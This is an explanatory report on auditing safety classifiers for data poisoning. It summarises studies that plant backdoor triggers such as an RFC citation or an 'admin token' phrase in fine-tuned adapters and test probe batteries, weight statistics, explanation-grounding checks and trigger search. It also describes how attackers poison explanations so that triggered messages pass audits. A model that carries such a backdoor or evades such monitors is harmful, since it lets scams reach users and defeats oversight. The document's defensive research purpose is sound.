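### A broad screen, then fresh texts

A class that raises an alarm will usually look worse than it is. A class with a true miss rate of 10% has about a one in eight chance of 14 or more misses in a sample of 100. The observed miss rate in those samples averages 15%, because the auditor has selected them for having many misses.

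The remedy is to screen every class, then retest the flagged ones with fresh texts and estimate their miss rates from the fresh texts alone. The retest also catches false alarms, so the first screen can use a lower alarm level. Suppose the company screens its 40 classes with 100 texts each and flags any class with ten or more misses. This screen will flag a class with a true miss rate of 15% in 94% of cases, and will also flag about one sound class per audit.

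If the screen flags three classes, the company tests each with 200 fresh texts. The Bonferroni correction now covers only three tests, so each is allowed a 1.7% chance of a false alarm (0.05/3), which puts the alarm level at 18 misses in 200. A class with a 15% miss rate would reach that level 99.6% of the time. The whole audit takes 4,600 queries and has a 94% chance of detecting such a class, compared with 65% for the single-stage audit of 4,000 queries. The risk of any false alarm is still below 5%.

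*CORE-RL* (2026) similarly recommends testing the reliability of automated control systems with a small sample first, and extending it only if the early results suggest that the system could still pass. Each failure increases the sample size needed to certify a low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 5%, an auditor needs 59 texts if there are no misses, 93 if there is one, and 124 if there are two. However, an auditor who keeps adding texts to the same sample and checks after each batch will eventually reach almost any fixed alarm level by chance. The auditor should therefore fix the number of fresh texts in advance.

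The fresh texts should also come from new templates and, where possible, new sources. Otherwise the second stage may only confirm that the classifier responds unusually to one template.

### What an alarm establishes

A confirmed alarm shows that the classifier fails on an input class more often than it should, but not that anyone intended this. If the vendor's training data contained thousands of genuine delivery notices and hardly any delivery scams, the classifier could have learned that messages about parcels are harmless. The miss rate and the paired test results would look the same as if someone had poisoned the data.

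Accidental shortcuts of this kind are common in safety classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. One of them, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) traces this behaviour to training data in which phrases such as "ignore instructions" appear often in attacks and seldom in harmless texts. The model learns to react to the phrase, so it flags harmless texts that contain it and misses attacks without it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly explains that training does not penalise the shortcut unless it includes harmless examples that resemble attacks.

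The training data may not reveal intent either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that an investigator can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about what the data should look like. Poisoning is more likely if a failure is tied to an odd phrase with no natural connection to either label, or if one contributor supplied a batch of plainly mislabelled examples. Records of who added the examples may then be more useful than further tests of the classifier.

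### Reject, restrict, retrain or investigate

The company can protect its users before it knows the cause. If it receives 20 delivery scams a day, a 31% miss rate lets about six through, compared with two for the reference model. More will get through if fraudsters notice.

Rejecting the classifier makes sense if the failure is serious and another product does better on the same texts. It is also the safest response to signs of poisoning, because someone who planted one failure may have planted others that the audit did not test for.

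If the classifier is otherwise good, the company can restrict its use. It could, for example, send all messages about parcels to the reference model or to human reviewers, or apply a lower threshold to them. This requires a reliable way to recognise such messages, so it works better when the affected messages share a language or file format than when they share a style.

Retraining suits a failure that probably comes from scarce data. The vendor, or a buyer with the weights, adds correctly labelled examples of the class and trains the classifier further. The auditor should keep the test texts out of the new training data, or the next test will measure only memorisation. Retraining on delivery scams gives no assurance about any other planted failure.

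An investigation is worthwhile when the evidence points to tampering or when other customers may be at risk. Before contacting the vendor, the company should save the test texts, outputs, dates and, if available, the model file's hash, in case the vendor replaces the model. It can then ask for the training examples in the affected class and for access to earlier versions. If investigators can identify the version in which the failure first appears, they know which data to examine.

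### When a new version needs a new audit

An audit applies to one set of weights at one threshold. New fine-tuning data, a new adapter or a different base model can introduce a failure, so each requires a new audit. If only the threshold changes, the auditor can usually recompute the labels from saved scores without running new queries. The company should also test new classes when its own traffic changes, for example when it enters a new country.

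Buyers of a hosted service have no hash to check, but they can send the same few dozen texts every day and compare the scores. If the scores shift by more than they normally vary, the vendor has probably changed something, whether or not it announced an update.

Running the old and new versions on the same texts gives paired data, for which *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, recommends McNemar's test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which studies AI agents that repeatedly measure themselves on the same benchmark, expresses the net improvement as (2*q* − 1)*d*. Here *d* is the share of texts on which the versions disagree, and *q* is the share of those disagreements that favour the new version. Suppose that, on 4,000 harmful texts, the new classifier misses 45 that the old one caught and catches 15 that the old one missed. Then *d* is 1.5%, *q* is 25%,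 and the miss rate has risen by 0.75 percentage points. But if 30 of the 45 new misses are in one class of 100 texts, the miss rate for that class may have risen by 30 points, so the versions have to be compared class by class.

Test texts become less reliable with each use because the vendor of a hosted classifier receives every text the auditor submits and may add it to its training data, even without intending to cheat. The company should keep some texts that it has never sent to the vendor and replace part of the test set at each audit. It should also expect occasional false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve audits a year have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

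## A probe battery tried on poisoned adapters

A paired test checks one suspected feature at a time. An auditor who worries about a trigger but has no particular phrase in mind can use a probe battery, which adds each phrase from a fixed set to the start of the same harmful messages. If the classifier misses many messages with one phrase and few with the others, that phrase may be the trigger or resemble it. In May 2026, Lelle trained clean and poisoned adapters and measured how well a battery distinguished them.

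### The adapters and their trigger

Lelle fine-tuned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, to detect prompt injections. The data consisted of 546 training messages and 116 test messages. The defender in the study has the weights and can submit any text, but has no information about any trigger.

The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are numbered documents that define how the internet works, and engineers often cite them this way. With 25 poisoned examples, the phrase worked on all 60 injections in the test set, and accuracy matched the clean adapter's 95.7%.

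An accuracy of 95.7% on 116 messages means 111 correct labels, with an exact 95% interval of about 90% to 99%. A small loss of accuracy could therefore have gone unnoticed in that one comparison. But Lelle also trained three adapters at each of ten levels of poisoning. The average attack success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 56% with 19 and 94% with 24, while average accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% with no downward trend. Backdoors that worked only some of the time were the hardest to detect.

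### Which phrases activated the backdoor

Lelle first wanted to know whether the backdoor needed the exact trigger. The test used 42 phrases in ten categories, each placed in front of the harmful test messages. The table shows the average share of messages that each adapter labelled harmless:

| Category of phrase | Clean | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 0% | 100% | 100% |
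| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 0% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 0% | 81% | 90% |
| Section numbers alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| Other technical standards without a section number | 0% | 16% | 18% |
| Legal citations | 0% | 3% | 5% |
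| Random rare words | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Claims of authority | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The model learned to react to "RFC" and a number, rather than to a more general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, as Lelle had expected. In the adapter with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations worked as triggers 96% of the time, while phrases with the same structure, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked 17% of the time. Removing the section number from an RFC citation made little difference.

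Weaker backdoors depended more on the exact trigger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked on 53% of messages and other RFC citations worked on 26%; with 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. Each column comes from a single adapter, and some categories contain only a few phrases, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between RFCs and other standards is too large to explain this way.

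One type of technical citation cannot stand in for the others. A single RFC citation, with any number, would have exposed a strong version of this backdoor almost as well as the trigger itself, while a battery with ISO and NIST citations but no RFC would have produced a much weaker signal. An auditor with room for 40 phrases should therefore choose 40 distinctive words rather than ten words in four variations each. The messaging company might include courier firms, payment services, standards bodies and job titles, with one or two phrases for each name.

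*TokenScanner* (2026) offers some independent support for testing near matches. It describes a way to find triggers in image-generator adapters by scanning the model's whole vocabulary. Most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens that the model represents similarly, also produced the planted behaviour. Image generators are a different kind of model, so this shows only that inexact triggers also occur outside Lelle's adapters.

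### Two statistics for a battery

A battery produces one rate per phrase, and the auditor needs to reduce these to something comparable across adapters. For a phrase *p*, let *r*ₚ be the share of harmful test messages that the adapter labels harmless when *p* comes first. With *m* phrases in the battery, Lelle defines

mean_attack_rate = (sum of all *r*ₚ)/*m*

outlier_gap = (largest *r*ₚ) − mean_attack_rate.

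Here are both statistics for three invented adapters and a battery of five phrases:

| Phrase added | Clean | Narrow backdoor | Broad backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites RFC 9110 | 2% | 46% | 92% |
| Cites ISO 27001 | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Cites a statute | 0% | 1% | 88% |
| Three rare words | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Claims to be from management | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| **mean_attack_rate** | **1%** | **10%** | **90%** |
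| **outlier_gap** | **1 point** | **36 points** | **2 points** |

outlier_gap detects a narrow backdoor, which reacts to one phrase in the battery and ignores the rest. mean_attack_rate detects a broad one, which reacts to many. In the last column, every phrase works about equally well, so no phrase stands out and outlier_gap is almost as low as for the clean adapter.

mean_attack_rate also detects narrow backdoors in a small battery, but loses this ability as the battery grows. If the second adapter faced 100 phrases and still missed 46% with one and 1% with each of the others, its mean would be 1.45%, barely above the clean adapter's 1%. outlier_gap would rise to about 45 points.

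Lelle's real adapters mostly fell between these extremes. With 20 poisoned examples, the mean was 9% and the gap 44 points. With 25, the mean was 30% and the gap 70 points, because several of the battery's 21 phrases cited RFCs and the others had little effect. An adapter with only five poisoned examples had the same low scores as a clean one, which is correct, since its backdoor did not work, but it means a battery cannot reveal a failed attempt to plant a backdoor.

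Neither statistic subtracts the misses that occur without any added phrase. This mattered little in the study because the phrases made the clean adapter more likely to flag injections, and its mean was only 0.2%. The messaging company's classifier misses 5% of harmful messages even without an added phrase, so a mean near 5% would not help the auditor detect poisoning. The auditor should therefore start with messages that the classifier flags when no phrase is added, as in a paired test.

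### Detection with and without the right words

To see how well the statistics separate clean from poisoned adapters, Lelle calculated both for 34 adapters. Four were clean, and 30 had between 15 and 24 poisoned examples. The full battery had 21 phrases: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five sets of rare words and five claims of authority. Lelle then removed the trigger, as a real auditor would not know it, and finally removed every RFC citation:

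| Battery | AUC of outlier_gap | AUC of mean_attack_rate | Poisoned adapters detected with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 phrases | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either statistic |
| 20 phrases, without the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either statistic |
| 15 phrases, without any RFC | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 with the gap (83%), 26 with the mean (87%) |

The AUC in this table measures how well the audit method separates poisoned adapters from clean ones, unlike the AUROC that a vendor reports for a classifier, which compares harmful texts with harmless ones. The 30 poisoned and four clean adapters form 120 pairs. An AUC of 1.000 means that the poisoned adapter had the higher value in all 120, and 0.908 means that it did in the equivalent of 109.

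Removing the trigger from the battery did not reduce detection, because the other RFC citations activated the same backdoor. Even with no RFC citations in the battery, both statistics flagged every adapter trained on 20 or more poisoned examples. Most of the remaining signal came from citations of other standards. A citation of ISO 27001 made the two adapters with the strongest backdoors miss more than a third of the harmful messages.

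All the undetected adapters had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors worked only part of the time. Between them, the two statistics missed six adapters, but only three were missed by both. An auditor who raised an alarm when either statistic was too high would have caught 27 of the 30 poisoned adapters, still without flagging any of the four clean ones.

### What four clean adapters can establish

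Lelle set each alarm level at the highest value among the four clean adapters. For the battery without the trigger, these levels were a gap of 2.5 percentage points and a mean of 0.8%. The four clean adapters could not set off a false alarm, because their own scores determined the alarm levels. "No false alarms" therefore applies only to those four. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have about a one in five chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the false alarm rate in practice could be 20% or more.

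In the later experiments, one of three additional clean adapters had a gap of 3.1 points, above the alarm level. Lelle does not remark on it. That adapter was tested with a larger battery of about 45 phrases, and the highest of 45 rates will tend to be higher than the highest of 20, even when the adapter is clean. An alarm level for outlier_gap is therefore valid only for the battery the auditor used to set it.

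The alarm levels are also very small for a test with 60 harmful messages. One missed message changes a phrase's rate by 1.7 points, so two misses with the same phrase can come close to the gap alarm level or exceed it. The mean is even more sensitive to an unusual message, because a single message missed with every phrase in the battery would raise it by 1.7 points, about twice its alarm level. Using more test messages and reading the messages behind an alarm would each reduce both problems.

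For the messaging company, a reasonable battery might add each of 40 candidate phrases to 100 harmful messages that the classifier flags without them, which takes 4,000 queries. The auditor would do the same with a few dozen neutral phrases and with a reference model. The auditor would then run a second paired test of the phrases that stand out, using fresh messages and correcting for the number of phrases retested. This procedure doesn't rely on Lelle's alarm levels, which have no particular meaning for another task.

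### A larger model and another family

Lelle repeated parts of the study on other base models. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B was easier to poison. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 96% of harmful messages on average, compared with 31% in the smaller model. Accuracy was slightly better than before, so a buyer should not treat a vendor's use of a larger model as protection.

The battery worked well on the larger model. When it included other RFC citations but not the exact trigger, it flagged all six poisoned adapters at the original alarm level and passed the one clean adapter. The gaps were 38 to 85 points for the poisoned adapters and 1.6 points for the clean one. Most of these margins are so wide that the problems with the alarm level hardly matter. But Lelle tested only one adapter at each level of poisoning, so the experiment gives little idea of how much results vary.

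The next test used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. With the same trigger and 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 97%, 90% and 30% of messages in three training runs. The battery flagged all three adapters and passed the clean one. But the Llama adapters had learned to react to a different part of the trigger, as the two with strong backdoors show:

| How the added phrase begins | Number of phrases | First adapter | Second adapter |
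|---|---|---|---|
| "per" as a separate word | 14 | 96% | 89% |
| "PER" in capitals | 1 | 8% | 5% |
| "perfunctory" | 1 | 90% | 85% |
| Anything else | 25 | 10% | 6% |

These adapters reacted to "per", the first word of the trigger, and largely ignored "RFC". Citations of other standards worked better as triggers than citations of other RFCs because more of them began with "per". The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" was meant to be a control, but it activated the backdoor because the first token Llama produces for "perfunctory" is the same as the token for "per".

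Lelle doesn't know why the word differed between the two model families. Qwen's word is rare in ordinary text and Llama's is common, so an auditor could not have predicted both from a simple rule about rarity. The battery's success on Llama also looks partly lucky, because Lelle had chosen the phrases with technical citations in mind and 16 of the 41 happened to begin with the letters "per". A battery should therefore include phrases with varied ordinary opening words as well as varied names. The auditor should also read the individual rates, because a high rate on a control phrase may be a clue.

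### Adapters of other ranks

The rank of an adapter limits how much it can change the base model. All the adapters so far had rank 16. Lelle trained others with ranks 8 and 32, again on Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

| Rank | Attack success with 25 poisoned examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% (three runs) | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% (one run) | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% (three runs) | 95.4% |

A lower rank weakened the backdoor without hurting accuracy, but a buyer should not treat a low rank as a safeguard. The experiment used only one poisoning level at each rank, and a trigger that works half the time is still useful to an attacker who can send several messages.

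The paper concludes that the battery also transfers to every rank tested. It reports attack success and weight measurements for ranks 8 and 32, but no battery scores. Given how strongly the trigger worked at rank 32, a battery with RFC citations would probably have detected those adapters. Testing the half-strength backdoors at rank 8 would have been more informative.

### The trigger on which outlier_gap failed

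In the last experiment, Lelle changed the trigger to "system override authorized by admin token A7X". This phrase is about twice as long as the RFC citation, and nearly all its words are common. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 82%, 90% and 67% of harmful messages in three runs, and accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%.

This backdoor was much narrower. In one adapter, the phrase still worked 78% of the time after replacing "authorized" with "approved" or changing the final code, and 42% of the time in capitals. No other category of phrase worked more than 3% of the time on average in any of the three adapters, even the claims of authority, which have a similar meaning. Lelle suggests that the model learned a combination of several words because there was no single rare word it could rely on.

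When the battery contained the trigger or its close variants, outlier_gap was between 62 and 83 points. Without them, it could not separate the poisoned adapters from the clean one:

| Adapter | outlier_gap without related phrases | mean_attack_rate without related phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.9 points | 0.4% |
| Poisoned, first run | 1.9 points | 1.4% |
| Poisoned, second run | 2.5 points | 0.8% |
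| Poisoned, third run | 3.1 points | 1.9% |

The clean adapter had a larger outlier_gap than two of the poisoned ones. This follows from the metric's definition, since it works only when at least one phrase in the battery has a strong effect. The other metric, mean_attack_rate, did somewhat better. At the original alarm level of 0.8%, it flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was borderline.

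That is weak evidence that the mean can detect such a backdoor. The battery had about 25 phrases left, or 1,500 combinations of phrase and harmful message. The clean adapter missed about six, and the poisoned ones missed about 12 to 28. A single message that an adapter misses with every phrase would add about 25 misses, so it could produce a difference of this size. The comparison also included only one clean adapter.

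The trigger in this test was seven words long with an obvious theme, and a sensible auditor might well have included a phrase about administrators. The battery did contain claims of authority, but they didn't help because they used different words. An auditor would be even less likely to come close enough to an unguessable phrase.

### Detecting poisoning from the weights

A buyer with the adapter file can look for signs of poisoning without running the classifier. Lelle's method measures how much the adapter changes each of the base model's weight matrices. An adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B changes 196 matrices. The size of each matrix's change is the square root of the average squared change to its entries. The method then takes the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, which is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

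On the original 34 adapters, this statistic had an AUC of 1.000. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The calculation takes less than a second and does not require the auditor to guess any part of the trigger. It also caught all six adapters that one or other battery statistic had missed. Lelle then concluded that an auditor could rely on the weights alone, but the later experiments changed this assessment.

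On Qwen 2.5 7B, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.65. A simpler statistic, the average size of the changes, also did poorly there, but worked on Llama:

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC of the standard deviation | AUC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.000 |

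Random variation explains the failure on the 7B model. Fine-tuning starts from random numbers, so even clean adapters differ slightly from one another. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the spread among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of the spread on the 7B model. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried reached an AUC of 0.70 on the 7B model, and the best one caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

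Some of the 7B adapters were trained on so few poisoned examples that their backdoors barely worked, which made the test harder. This can't be the main reason for the failure, because adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked 96% of the time, had the same average score as the clean ones.

In a comment posted after the paper, Lelle reports that the standard deviation again had an AUC of 1.000 on Qwen 2.5 14B. If so, the method doesn't simply get worse as models grow, and an auditor can't tell from a model's size whether it will work.

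The perfect result on Llama could be due to chance. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one in 20 chance of ranking all the poisoned ones higher, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. Four of them produced this ranking, but they are closely related and cannot count as four separate confirmations.

The alarm level depends on the adapter's rank, even on a single base model. The statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, again with three of each. But the alarm level set at rank 16 flagged none of the adapters at rank 8 and all of them, clean and poisoned, at rank 32. To use the detector, a buyer would have to train several clean adapters with the vendor's base model, rank and probably training settings. A buyer who can do that might prefer to use one of those adapters as the classifier.

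Lelle calls this the first systematic study of detecting backdoors from adapter weights, but *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* had appeared three months earlier. It calibrated a detector on one set of adapters and tested it on another, for three base models.

Lelle also investigated which parts of the model carried the backdoor by running the poisoned adapter on 30 messages with the trigger while replacing the output of selected parts with the clean adapter's output. The most effective replacement, of one component in layers 18 to 21 of the model's 28, reduced attack success from 73% to 3%. That component belongs to the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Replacing a component of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, never reduced the rate below 47%. This method helps explain a backdoor that the auditor has already found,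 but it requires both the trigger and a clean adapter.

### How strong the evidence is

The study is a single-author preprint, and no one seems to have published an independent replication or detailed criticism. Lelle has published code, data and adapters, and the models are small, so repeating the work would take fairly little effort and compute.

The best-supported finding is that a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged. It held across two model families, three ranks and two triggers, and agrees with what Bowers and colleagues found in much larger classifiers. The evidence that the battery can detect strong backdoors when it contains related words is also convincing, because the gaps were usually tens of points. The AUC of about 0.92 without related words is much less secure. It depends on four clean adapters, and on the fact that the RFC trigger happened to have a weak effect on citations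 of other standards. The second trigger had no such effect, and detecting it without related phrases largely failed.

The adapter in the component-replacement experiment had an attack success rate of 100% on the 60 harmful test messages, but 73% on the 30 messages used in that experiment. Lelle attributes the difference partly to the smaller sample. If the 30 messages came from the same test set, the smaller sample cannot explain any of the difference, because an adapter that misses all 60 would miss any 30 of them. Some unreported condition must have differed between the two tests, though the reduction to 3% is still large.

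A preliminary comparison with older detection methods has a similar problem. It used three clean adapters and three trained on data with 15 poisoned examples. Lelle describes the poisoned adapters as having full-strength backdoors, although the main results give an average attack success rate of 31% at that level. A version of Neural Cleanse, which searches for phrases that flip the label, separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. STRIP adds harmless text to each message and treats an unusually stable label as a sign of a backdoor. It ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one, because the clean adapters kept flagging the injections whatever text surrounded them. An auditor who adopts a published method should first check on known adapters that a high score indicates a backdoor.

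All the adapters learned the same task from the same dataset, so the study doesn't show how a battery performs on classifiers for fraud, threats or hate speech. Prompt injections may be an unusual case because many contain instructions or appeals to authority that resemble the probe phrases. The battery placed every phrase at the start of the message, so testing for a trigger that works only at the end would have required more versions.

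Finally, Lelle's attacker did not try to avoid detection. A real attacker could get any widely used battery and check an adapter against it before release, so a good result on a public list of phrases is less reassuring than the same result on a private one. The messaging company should therefore write most of its own phrases and, as with its test messages, keep them from the vendor.

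## Using explanations and weights when they are available

A probe battery can expose a backdoor only if one of its phrases is close to the trigger. An auditor who can see the classifier's explanations or weights can look for a backdoor without guessing phrases. Researchers have tried methods for doing this mostly on models they poisoned themselves, so it is less clear how well they work on a vendor's product.

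### Comparing an explanation with the message

Some text classifiers are chat models that can write a short reason for each label. The reason can be plausible but have nothing to do with how the model chose the label, and a poisoned model can write one that justifies the label the attacker wanted.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, therefore don't try to establish whether an explanation is true. Their method, Groundedness Drift, measures only whether the explanation still describes the message. It judges one message at a time, so the messaging company could run it on live traffic. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because the attacker's own messages contain it. The method has four steps:

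1. The auditor asks the classifier to label a few hundred clean messages and summarise each in one short sentence.
2. The auditor calculates each summary's drift, which is high when the summary has little in common with the message.
3. For each label, the auditor sets a threshold that 5% of the clean messages with that label exceed.
4. When a new message arrives, the auditor calculates its drift in the same way and sends it for review if the drift is above the threshold for its label.

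The drift of a summary is

*D* = 1 − max(*G*₁, *G*₂).

*G*₁ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the message, excluding words like "the" and a few stock explanatory terms. *G*₂ is the summary's highest similarity to any single clause of the message, measured using TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. Taking the larger of the two favors the summary when the measures disagree.

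The threshold depends on the label the classifier gave, since nobody knows the correct label of a new message. Suppose the company has 256 clean messages, of which the classifier labelled 200 harmless and 56 harmful. The thresholds come out at 0.75 for "harmless" and 0.60 for "harmful", perhaps because summaries of harmful messages tend to repeat the offending words. Here are three invented messages, assuming that *G*₁ is the larger measure each time:

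| Message | Label | Summary | Content words found in message | Drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you free on Saturday? We could walk by the river." | Harmless | "A Saturday walk by the river with friends" | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | Accept |
| "Give me your password or I will post your photos." | Harmful | "A threat to post private photos" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | Accept |
| "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £2 fee within the hour." (plus a trigger) | Harmless | "A friendly chat about weekend plans" | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | Review |

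The method catches the third message because its summary is wrong as well as its label. If the classifier had written "The sender wants a £2 fee for a parcel on hold", the drift would have been low and the message would have passed, even though a human reader would see that the summary contradicts the label. The method computes drift by comparing the summary with the message, and uses the label only to choose the threshold.

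It also counts only matching words, so a good summary in different words can look suspicious, and an English summary of a Portuguese message would share almost no words with it. The company would need a separate threshold for each language, or summaries in the language of the message.

### How well Groundedness Drift worked

Liu and Zou tested the method on two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They fine-tuned both for five tasks and planted four types of backdoor, activated by rare words, pairs of rare tokens, a fixed sentence or a more natural-sounding sentence. They trained three models for each combination and used 256 clean texts for calibration, 200 clean texts for testing and 300 texts containing the trigger. Before any audit, the backdoors worked on at least 98.7% of triggered texts.

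The table shows the worst result among the four types of backdoor. AUROC measures how well drift separates triggered texts from clean ones. An attack passes if the classifier gives the text the attacker's label and the audit accepts the text.

| Task | Qwen: lowest AUROC | Qwen: most attacks passing | Mistral: lowest AUROC | Mistral: most attacks passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.7% | 0.995 | 0.4% |
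| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.996 | 0.6% | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| Types of question | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 0.983 | 1.9% | 0.994 | 1.4% |
| News topics | 0.749 | 50.3% | 0.993 | 1.0% |

The weak case was Qwen on news topics with the natural-sounding sentence as the trigger. On Mistral, only 1.0% of attacks got through with the same topics and trigger, so the failure seems to depend on how a particular model writes its summaries. An auditor can't tell in advance which kind of model the vendor has supplied. Asking for several summaries may help. On one of the Qwen models, averaging the drift of five randomly sampled summaries let 23.7% of attacks through, though it also sent 7% of clean texts for review.

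Checking whether the explanation supports the label worked much worse. In one such method, adapted from Chain-of-Scrutiny, the model writes out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning fits the answer. At least 42% of attacks passed this check in every combination of model, task and backdoor.

These results probably overstate how well Groundedness Drift works. The thresholds in the comparison were set on the 200 clean test texts, not the 256 calibration texts. The false alarm rate was at most 3.7%, but this doesn't show that a threshold set on one sample will keep the rate that low on another. With four news topics, 256 calibration texts provide about 64 per label, so roughly three texts determine each threshold.

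The poisoning was also heavy, at 10% of the training data, whereas a few dozen examples can be enough to poison a model. A lightly poisoned model might write better summaries. In the toxicity experiments, the attacker's label was "toxic", so they tested planted false alarms. They did not test harmful messages that pass as harmless, which the messaging company worries about more.

### When the attacker also poisons the explanations

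An attacker who expects this audit can poison the explanations too. Liu and Zou tested this with Qwen on the news task, using models whose summaries of triggered texts looked grounded. With a threshold that sent 10% of clean texts for review, 69% to 92% of attacks passed Groundedness Drift. For three of the four backdoor types, the AUROC was below 0.5, so triggered texts usually looked better grounded than clean ones.

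The researchers also developed a stronger audit, Unsupported Groundedness, for texts that pass the first. It asks the classifier for a label and two exact quotations that support it. After checking that the quotations really occur in the text, it asks the classifier to label various parts of the text and calculates two scores:

- Support drift is the share of quotations that receive the most common other label when read alone, minus the share that receive the original label.
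- Document drift is the share of further checks that count against the original label. These checks cover up to five sections of the text, the quotations joined together, and the text with the quotations removed.

If a trigger makes the classifier label a football report "science", but the classifier labels both passages quoted as evidence "sports" when it reads them alone, the support drift is 1 − 0 = 1. If the original label stays the same after the auditor removes the quotations, that also counts against the label, since the quoted evidence was apparently not needed. The auditor converts each score to a percentile among clean texts and uses the higher percentile.

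With the same 10% of clean texts going to review, 46% to 63% of attacks still passed. Sending 20% to review only reduced this to between 43% and 51%. The audit also made an average of about nine calls to the classifier per clean text, with a limit of 12, so a company with a million messages a day would make roughly nine million calls a day.

The poisoned classifier evaluates its own evidence, and an accurate quotation can still contain the trigger. Another model could evaluate the quotations instead. But a company willing to run a second model on every message might as well have it classify the whole message and compare the two labels, which requires no explanations.

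### Searching for a trigger with the weights

A buyer with the weights can let an algorithm look for triggers. Trigger search tries to find a short phrase that changes the labels of many different texts when it is added to them. For a label *y* that an attacker might want, it looks for the phrase *t* that minimises

the average of *L*(*y*, *f*(*t* + *x*)) over clean texts *x* with other labels,

where *f* is the classifier and *L* is a loss that is small when the classifier confidently gives the label *y*. The weights make this much faster than trying every phrase. From them the auditor can calculate a gradient, which estimates how replacing each word of the phrase would change the loss. The algorithm tests the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

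Guo, Wang and Cohn (2022), in *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers*, used this approach on small classifiers with only 50 clean texts per label. They searched for phrases of one or two words and calculated

gap = *S* + (*M*₁ − *M*₂).

*S* is the success rate of the best phrase found. *M*₁ is the median success rate of the ten best phrases for the suspected label, and *M*₂ is the same figure for the other labels. If the best phrase works on 100% of texts and the medians are 96% and 35%, the gap is 1.61. The method raises an alarm when the gap is above 1.

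The method caught 52 of 53 poisoned classifiers but also flagged three of the 11 clean ones, all of which detect offensive tweets. For the clean BERT-type and older models trained on this task, the search found pairs of offensive words that made almost any tweet count as offensive, which is correct behaviour. The best phrases for making offensive tweets pass as inoffensive worked on only about 40% of them. The messaging company should therefore concentrate on phrases that turn "harmful" into "harmless" and read the phrases before drawing conclusions.

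A search for trigger words can fail if the classifier has learned something other than a word. In one experiment, the intended trigger was the word "waitress", which appeared in fluent sentences written by a language model. The search never found the word, and Guo and colleagues discovered that adding it to ordinary sentences worked less than 10% of the time. The classifier had apparently learned the style of the generated sentences instead. The gap was still suspicious, at 1.08 and 1.17 for the two possible labels, but these values were only slightly above the 0.95 of a clean classifier.

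#### Trigger search on current models

Hughes and colleagues tested trigger search on six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of this work concerned models that write text. The backdoors made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, or write negatively about a subject. The researchers assumed that the defender knew which behaviour to look for.

The simplest search adds one candidate trigger at a time to a set of prompts. One such scan tested a list of suspected triggers and 12,000 random tokens. For most of the models, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. On Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Poisoning had made these models easier to manipulate in general, so the scan showed that something was wrong but did not identify the trigger.

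Gradient search had the same problem. It found strings that made the models answer harmful requests, but none was the planted trigger. A variant that also tried to change how the model represents refusal internally was better at producing harmful answers, but it recovered no triggers. A third method uses curvature, which describes how the gradient itself changes, to measure how sharply a token disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. The theory is that a planted trigger does this more than an ordinary manipulative string. This method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

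A classifier doesn't refuse requests, so an auditor would have to redesign the curvature method before using it. The auditor also needs the exact trigger less, because a phrase that makes 90% of threats pass as harmless is a serious fault whoever caused it. Unpoisoned classifiers can have such phrases too, so the auditor should run the same search on a reference model if its weights are available.

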